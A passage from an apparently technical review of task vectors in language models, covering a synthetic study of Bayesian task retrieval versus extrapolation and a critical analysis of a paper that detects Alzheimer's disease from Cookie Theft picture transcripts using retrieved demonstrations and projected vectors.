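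A blend probably suits this task because a diagonal position lies between two basic ones. The demonstrations are also a weak baseline, since neither model learns these relations well from examples.

### Tasks outside the training distribution

It is hard to establish that a task is new to a language model trained on much of the internet. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial data. In the simplest case, each sequence is a series of rolls of a biased die, and the model must predict the next roll. Each die is a task, and the model must infer from the rolls which die produced them. They ran similar experiments with linear regression and with Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before.

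With a few known tasks, the hidden state after $t$ tokens is approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\theta_k$ is the vector for task $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and sum to one. In the experiments, they closely followed the probability that Bayes' rule gives to each task. When Yan and colleagues replaced them with random weights, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks, so the model does use them.

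Yan and colleagues call this mode *Bayesian task retrieval*. It cannot handle every new task, because a mixture of known tasks stays within their range. If the known dice show a six between 10% and 50% of the time, no mixture of them can predict a six with a probability of 80%. For a die that shows a six 80% of the time, the model has to count how often each face has come up. They call this second mode *extrapolative task learning*.

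To see when models use retrieval and when they use extrapolation, Yan and colleagues trained them on sequences of which 90% came from three common tasks and the rest from a varying number of rare tasks. The models mostly used retrieval when there were few rare tasks, but with many rare tasks and enough training they shifted towards extrapolation and did better on new tasks. The shift seems to be caused by having little data for each rare task. When the researchers held that amount fixed, the shift disappeared over the range they could test, whereas making the model wider only delayed it.

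Both modes can exist in the same model, in separate parts of the hidden state. On new tasks, the hidden states of models trained on many rare tasks were nearly orthogonal to the space spanned by the common tasks' vectors. The researchers suppressed either that space or a second one, which they had found by optimisation on rare tasks. The table gives the resulting increase in error as a percentage of the total improvement that context brings:

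| Data | Task-vector space, common tasks | Task-vector space, new tasks | Second space, common tasks | Second space, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Each mode depends almost entirely on its own space. A vector made by mixing the vectors of familiar tasks would therefore miss most of what these models use on new tasks. Copying a whole hidden state, as Hendel and colleagues did, would include both spaces, but experiments that suppress a space don't test whether such a copy can replace the examples of a new task.

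The evidence from pretrained language models is less direct. In 12 such models, Yan and colleagues compared ordinary word tasks, such as antonyms, with versions that altered the input or the answer in an unnatural way. The altered tasks again produced states nearly orthogonal to the ordinary tasks' vectors, though Gemma-3-4B was an exception to the overall pattern. However, in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any unrelated vector is nearly orthogonal to a few others. The small models provide stronger evidence because the researchers watched the separation develop during training and then intervened on it. They did not intervene on the pretrained models.

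Some tasks may have no stable vector. Yan and colleagues also inserted strings of matched brackets among random symbols, so that predicting the next bracket could depend on one far back in the sequence. Even after a long context, the task and the last three brackets did not determine the hidden state, which varied with the whole string of brackets so far. Averaging these states would discard information that the model needs for its next prediction.

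## A fine-grained test: detecting Alzheimer's disease from transcripts

Many tests of task vectors use tasks that a model can already partly do, such as naming capitals or forming plurals. In *Beyond Plain Demos*, Su, Yin and colleagues gave a language model the harder task of distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using transcripts of each person describing the same picture. They posted the paper in November 2025 and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

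Task vectors did worse than demonstrations on all three test sets, and one of the two injection rules did no better than zero-shot prompting. Su and colleagues attribute this to the usual way of injecting a vector and propose another. Their results support part of this explanation, but they set up the older methods in an unusual way, which makes the failure hard to interpret.

### One picture, two groups of speakers

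The picture, which clinicians call the Cookie Theft picture, comes from a standard language examination. *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026) describes it as a kitchen scene in which children are stealing cookies, one of them on a tipping stool, while a woman does the dishes at an overflowing sink. Each speaker describes the scene, and the model receives only a transcript.

Su and colleagues call the task fine-grained because everyone describes the same picture of a kitchen, so the two groups' transcripts have much the same content. The model's errors illustrate how small the differences are. Some patients mention the sink, the stool and the jar in good order, and the model classifies them as healthy despite their hesitations or a wrong word, such as "ladder" for "stool". Healthy speakers sometimes joke about things that are not in the picture, such as a race horse jumping through the window, and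 the model classifies them as patients.

They also call the task out-of-distribution, in two senses. The model has probably seen very little such data in training, because privacy concerns and the cost of collection keep it scarce and not publicly available. Two of the test sets are also meant to differ from the collection that supplies the demonstrations.

That collection is ADReSS, which Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, matched for age and gender to reduce bias. All the demonstrations come from its training part, which has 54 patients and 54 controls. The test sets are the rest of ADReSS (24 patients and 24 controls) and two larger or less balanced collections, Lu (42 transcripts) and Pitt (549 transcripts).

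Su and colleagues list 15 patients and 27 controls for Lu, and 243 patients and 306 controls for Pitt, but they seem to have swapped the two groups. *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (2026) reports 306 Pitt recordings from people with dementia and 243 from healthy controls. The results in *Beyond Plain Demos* also fit only the corrected numbers. For example, one of the trained classifiers in its comparison finds 96.29% of the patients in Lu, which matches 26 out of 27 but is not close to any whole number out of 15.

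The swap changes what counts as a poor score, because a model that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be right 55.7% of the time on Pitt and 64.3% on Lu.

### Accuracy with four pairs of demonstrations

The model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its weights unchanged. The prompt instructs it to act as a clinician specialising in dementia, explains the picture and gives the two possible answers. Because the prompt already specifies the task and the labels, a task vector only has to help the model tell the two groups apart, which is perhaps the hardest thing for a vector to do.

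Demonstrations come in pairs of one patient and one control. Su and colleagues tried one to four pairs and averaged ten runs each time. These are the accuracies with four randomly chosen pairs, with the score for a constant answer added for comparison:

| Method | ADReSS test | Lu | Pitt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Alzheimer's" | 50.0% | 64.3% | 55.7% |
| Zero-shot | 57.71% | 55.71% | 55.72% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 70.00% | 70.95% | 66.48% |
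| Vector, replacement | 62.92% | 63.57% | 60.27% |
| Vector, "additive" | 56.88% | 55.48% | 53.57% |

Replacement recovers between 40% and about 50% of the improvement from the demonstrations, while the additive rule recovers none. On Lu, even replacement scores slightly below a baseline that always gives the same answer.

Choosing demonstrations that resemble the query did not consistently improve the vectors' accuracy. With replacement, it lowered accuracy on the ADReSS test from 62.92% to 59.38%, raised it on Lu to 66.43% and made almost no difference on Pitt.

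The paper also reports F1-scores, which combine the share of patients found with the share of "Alzheimer's" answers that are right. They are a poor guide here. Always answering "Alzheimer's" would give an F1-score of 71.6 on Pitt, and the model with random demonstrations gets 70.24. But accuracy and F1 together, along with the corrected group sizes, make it possible to work out roughly how often the model gave each group the label "Alzheimer's" on Pitt:

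| Method | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49% | 36% |
| Vector, "additive" | 48% | 39% |
| Vector, replacement | 74% | 57% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 71% | 39% |

Replacement identifies as many patients as the demonstrations do, but mainly because it makes the model answer "Alzheimer's" more often for everyone. The rate of that answer is 17 points higher for patients than for people without the disease, compared with a difference of 13 points for zero-shot and 32 for demonstrations.

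### A puzzle at the final layer

Su and colleagues extracted and injected the vectors for these baselines at the final layer. Nearly all earlier work with extracted vectors had found that the middle layers worked best. Yang, Cho and Inoue, for example, used a Llama model with the same number of layers, 32, and added their vectors at layer 16.

The "additive" rule interpolates with $\gamma = 0.5$, so the patched state is half the query's state and half the vector. At the final layer, interpolating a fixed vector can only move the threshold between the two answers.

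Replacement at the final layer should do even worse, because a fixed vector then produces the same answer for every speaker. Drawing new random demonstrations for each speaker would make the answers vary, but the variation would be unrelated to diagnosis. Either way, the model would output "Alzheimer's" equally often for patients and controls, so its expected accuracy on the balanced ADReSS test would be 50%.

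The actual figure is 62.92%, with a standard deviation of 5.34 points over ten runs, which is too far from 50% to be luck. Answers that ignored the transcript also couldn't produce the 17-point gap on Pitt. Information about the query must therefore reach the answer somehow.

Retrieval could supply information about the query transcript when the demonstrations are chosen to resemble it, since the vector then depends on the query. But random retrieval does about as well. Perhaps the "final layer" in the experiments is the input to the last block, whose attention heads could still read the transcript. Or the model may not give its diagnosis in the first token. The instructions show the two labels in square brackets, so the answer might begin with a bracket. A patch after the last block affects only that first token, so the model would then choose the label from unpatched states. This is less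 likely than it sounds, because the vector comes from a prompt whose demonstrations show the labels without brackets.

The paper's description doesn't settle the matter, but the replacement figures can't come from the procedure as described, at least not from a single-token answer. It would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from them.

### Three explanations for the failure

Su and colleagues argue that task vectors fail here because they are injected at a single point, depend on the pseudo sample, and distort the hidden state.

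The dependence on the pseudo sample is almost certainly real in these experiments, but it may result from the choice of layer. By the final layer, the hidden state has largely turned into an answer, just as the hidden state at the arrow after "Estonia" had turned into "Tallinn". If the pseudo sample is another speaker's transcript, the vector contains a diagnosis of that speaker, and interpolating it with the query's state mixes that diagnosis with the query speaker's. A vector from a middle layer might depend on the pseudo sample much less, but the paper reports no experiment that varies only the pseudo sample.

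This would also explain a result that Su and colleagues interpret differently. When they gave the vector methods the demonstrations that their own retrieval method selects, accuracy stayed about the same or fell, although the same demonstrations clearly helped in the prompt. They conclude that a conventional vector cannot absorb such fine-grained information. But at the final layer, better demonstrations would mostly improve the diagnosis of the pseudo sample, which has no practical use.

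The argument about a single injection point is more plausible. Each transcript shows only a little of what separates the groups, so the model may need information from several, and Zheng and colleagues had some success with separate vectors at the answer tokens on categorisation tasks. However, the experiments don't test this, because Su and colleagues report one layer and one strength for the single-point methods, and a single point could be enough for this task at layer 14 but useless at layer 32. *Where and What Matters* (2025) found that the best places to insert task vectors vary significantly between tasks and models, in models that process images as well as text. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* accounts for this kind of variation by trying a range of layers and strengths and scoring each vector by its best result.

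Su and colleagues object that replacement and addition change both the direction and the length of the hidden state, which could distort its meaning. But changing the direction can't be a fault in general, because replacement in a middle layer changes it completely and still works well on simple tasks. A vector that makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Italy" also has to change the direction at some stage. The objection makes more sense as a claim about Alzheimer's detection, where a slightly wrong vector may do more harm than no vector.

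Even vectors placed properly, in the middle layers, would probably do worse than the demonstrations on the transcripts, though nobody has published the experiment. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, every fixed vector stayed at chance when LLaMA-2-13B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

### Contrasting demonstrations and a projected vector

The remedy in *Beyond Plain Demos* keeps the demonstrations in the prompt and changes both how they are picked and what happens at their separators. It has three steps:

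1. For each query, pick four pairs of demonstrations from the 108 training transcripts. One pair holds the patient and the control whose transcripts are most similar to the query, judged by the model's own final hidden states. Another holds the two least similar. The remaining pairs hold those closest to the query in length and those furthest from it.
2. For each of these eight demonstrations, pick eight further ones by the same rules. Run the model on them, followed by the demonstration's own transcript and a separator, and save the separator's state at every layer. Each demonstration thus serves as its own pseudo sample.
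3. Run the model on the query with its eight demonstrations. At every layer, modify the state at each demonstration's separator with the vector saved for it, and leave the query's separator alone.

The modification in step 3 is a projection. Let $h$ be the separator's state at some layer and $v$ the saved vector. The method first rescales $v$ to the average length $\mu$ of hidden states at that layer, then adds only the part of it that lies along $h$:

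$$\bar v = \mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \gamma\,\frac{\bar v\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h = \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\bar v\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)h$$

The strength $\gamma$ is 1 in the first and last eight layers and 0.2 in the sixteen between them.

Suppose $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 3)$, as before, and $\mu$ equals their common length, so that $\bar v = v$. Then $\bar v \cdot h = 6$ and $\lVert h\rVert^2 = 10$. With $\gamma = 1$, the new state is $1.6\,h = (4.8, 1.6)$. It is longer than $h$ but still points 18 degrees from the horizontal axis, whereas addition would have turned $h$ to 45 degrees. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the new state is $1.12\,h$.

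The vector $(2.6, -1.8)$ has the same length as $(1, 3)$ but a different direction, and it gives exactly the same two results. The method uses $v$ only to set one number, the factor by which $h$ grows (or shrinks, if the two vectors point in roughly opposite directions). Over eight separators and 32 layers, it injects 256 numbers, compared with about a million for full vectors.

Su and colleagues intend this, since they want to preserve the direction of the state, but it is a strange way to pass on fine-grained information. Each block works on a rescaled copy of the state, so the only effect of stretching a separator's state is that later updates change its direction less. Stretching has no effect in the last two layers, because no later attention head is affected by the difference.

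### What retrieval and projection each contribute

These are the accuracies with four pairs of demonstrations in the prompt, as the parts of the method come in:

| Demonstrations | Injection at their separators | ADReSS test | Lu | Pitt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 70.00% | 70.95% | 66.48% |
| Contrasting | None | 77.29% | 77.86% | 75.94% |
| Contrasting | Replacement | 69.38% | 75.71% | 72.82% |
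| Contrasting | Addition | 77.50% | 77.62% | 76.41% |
| Contrasting | Projection, random further demonstrations | 80.62% | 79.05% | 78.96% |
| Contrasting | Projection, contrasting further demonstrations | 85.83% | 81.43% | 79.42% |

On Pitt, better retrieval raises accuracy by 9.5 points, and projection adds another 3.5. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore comes from retrieval, which doesn't involve task vectors. The split is similar on Lu, but on the ADReSS test, projection contributes slightly more than retrieval.

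Most of the improvement on Pitt comes from mislabeling fewer controls. The model labels 39% of controls "Alzheimer's" with random demonstrations, about 17% with contrasting ones, and 15% with the full method. The share of patients it correctly identifies rises only from 71% to 75%, which would be a limitation in screening.

The effect of projection also depends on how the demonstrations are chosen. Projection made no significant difference on any test set when the demonstrations were random or chosen only for their similarity to the query. Su and colleagues suggest that it amplifies harmful cues as well as helpful ones.

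#### Overlap between the demonstrations and the Pitt test

The retrieval gain on Pitt may be somewhat too high. *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (2025) describes ADReSS as a subset of the Pitt corpus, and 549 is the size of the whole corpus. The 108 training transcripts therefore seem to be among the test items, although Su and colleagues report no overlap. For those queries, a search for the most similar transcript would return the query itself along with the right answer.

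If random demonstrations get about two thirds of those 108 right, correcting the rest would add 6.6 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because retrieval by similarity alone would also find the copies, and it gains only 3.2 points over random retrieval. The gains on Lu and the ADReSS test are about seven points each and cannot come from this overlap, so contrasting demonstrations do seem to help. Pitt is labeled out-of-distribution, but the overlap makes it a weaker test of transfer to new data than that label implies.

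#### Addition, replacement and stretching

Replacement beat addition by six to eight points at the query's separator but lost to it by two to eight points at the demonstrations' separators. Replacement may do worse there because, when applied at every layer, it keeps erasing what the model has just computed, as it did when Yang, Cho and colleagues repeatedly overwrote the last token. These results don't establish a general ranking of the two rules, because the two comparisons also differ in the layers they use and in whether the prompt needs to contain demonstrations, and the replacement result at the query's separator is itself puzzling.

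Addition's failure to help here is more surprising, because an added vector keeps all its 4,096 numbers, while a projected one keeps a single number and does better on every test set. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the state's direction does harm. But if "addition" again means interpolation, it leaves the state's length roughly unchanged, and projection changes only the length. The benefit might then come from the stretching, whatever vector determines its size.

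The saved vector and the state it modifies come from the same separator after the same transcript, and differ only in the demonstrations that came before. They probably point in similar directions, in which case the vector would stretch the state by about the same amount for every demonstration. A simple control would multiply each state by a fixed factor and use no vector. The paper's closest comparison uses random further demonstrations, which gain 3.0 of the 3.5 points on Pitt. On the ADReSS test they gain only 3.3 of 8.5, so the content of the vectors may matter there, but the remaining five points correspond to two or three people.

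#### How much the samples can support

The ten runs all use the same people, so their spread shows how much the method varies between runs, but not how the results would change with other speakers. The significance tests in *Beyond Plain Demos* also compare runs and have the same limitation. For a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is almost six percentage points with a sample of 48 people and slightly more with 42. On Pitt, it would be under two points if all 549 recordings were independent, but the corpus follows people over time, so some appear more than once.

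The full method beats random demonstrations by 10 to 16 points on three test sets, a gain large enough to take seriously. How much of that gain is due to projection is less certain, and all the results come from one model. Su and colleagues expect larger models to gain less in absolute terms but leave that experiment to future work.

The transcripts contain more information than ordinary prompting extracts. In the same paper, a version of BERT, a much smaller language model, reaches 81.25% on the ADReSS test and 77.05% on Pitt after training on labelled transcripts. The best run of the full method reaches 89.58% and 80.33%.

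It is also slow. In a timing test on one GPU, ordinary demonstrations took 16 seconds, the single-point vector methods about a minute, and the full method almost nine minutes. The vector methods are probably slower than the demonstrations because they extract a new vector for each query, and so lose the main practical benefit of a task vector. The full method could save some time by computing all 108 sets of saved vectors in advance, since they depend only on the training transcripts.

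### Other specialist tasks

Direct tests of task vectors on clinical classification are rare, and the closest studies use either a different kind of vector or a different task. *Navigating through the hidden embedding space* (2025) uses steering vectors to reduce bias in zero-shot predictions for mental health assessment. One of its data sets has 2,471 relevant items and 19,109 irrelevant ones. With classes this uneven, much of the benefit could come from shifting the model's decision threshold, which a single steering vector can do.

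*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a method for models that process images. It averages the outputs of attention heads over hundreds of examples, uses reinforcement learning to choose the heads, and then replaces their outputs. This substantially improves image classification. Hundreds of examples might also work better than eight for a task like the Cookie Theft transcripts, because each example contains so little evidence, but there are only 108 training transcripts.

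In medicine, demonstrations sometimes help little. For *SMMILE* (2025), medical experts wrote 111 problems with images and suitable worked examples, across six specialties. For most of the models tested, the examples improved only minimally on zero-shot performance, and a task vector cannot recover a gain that the demonstrations do not produce. Choosing demonstrations carefully can make them more useful. *MedICL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) matches them to the query by type of scan and part of the body, and checks them before use. Without any training, this beat the best zero-shot baseline by 7 to 14 points on three sets of questions about medical images, which is consistent with the gain from retrieval on the transcripts.

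Injection has worked better for writing medical reports. In *Advancing In-Context Learning for Efficient and Stable Medical Report Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) inject vectors into new queries and report better output on four benchmarks, including tests across hospitals and across diseases. Better style and structure can improve a report, and vectors often convey both well. These improvements don't help with diagnosing Alzheimer's from a description of a kitchen, because only the label has to be right.
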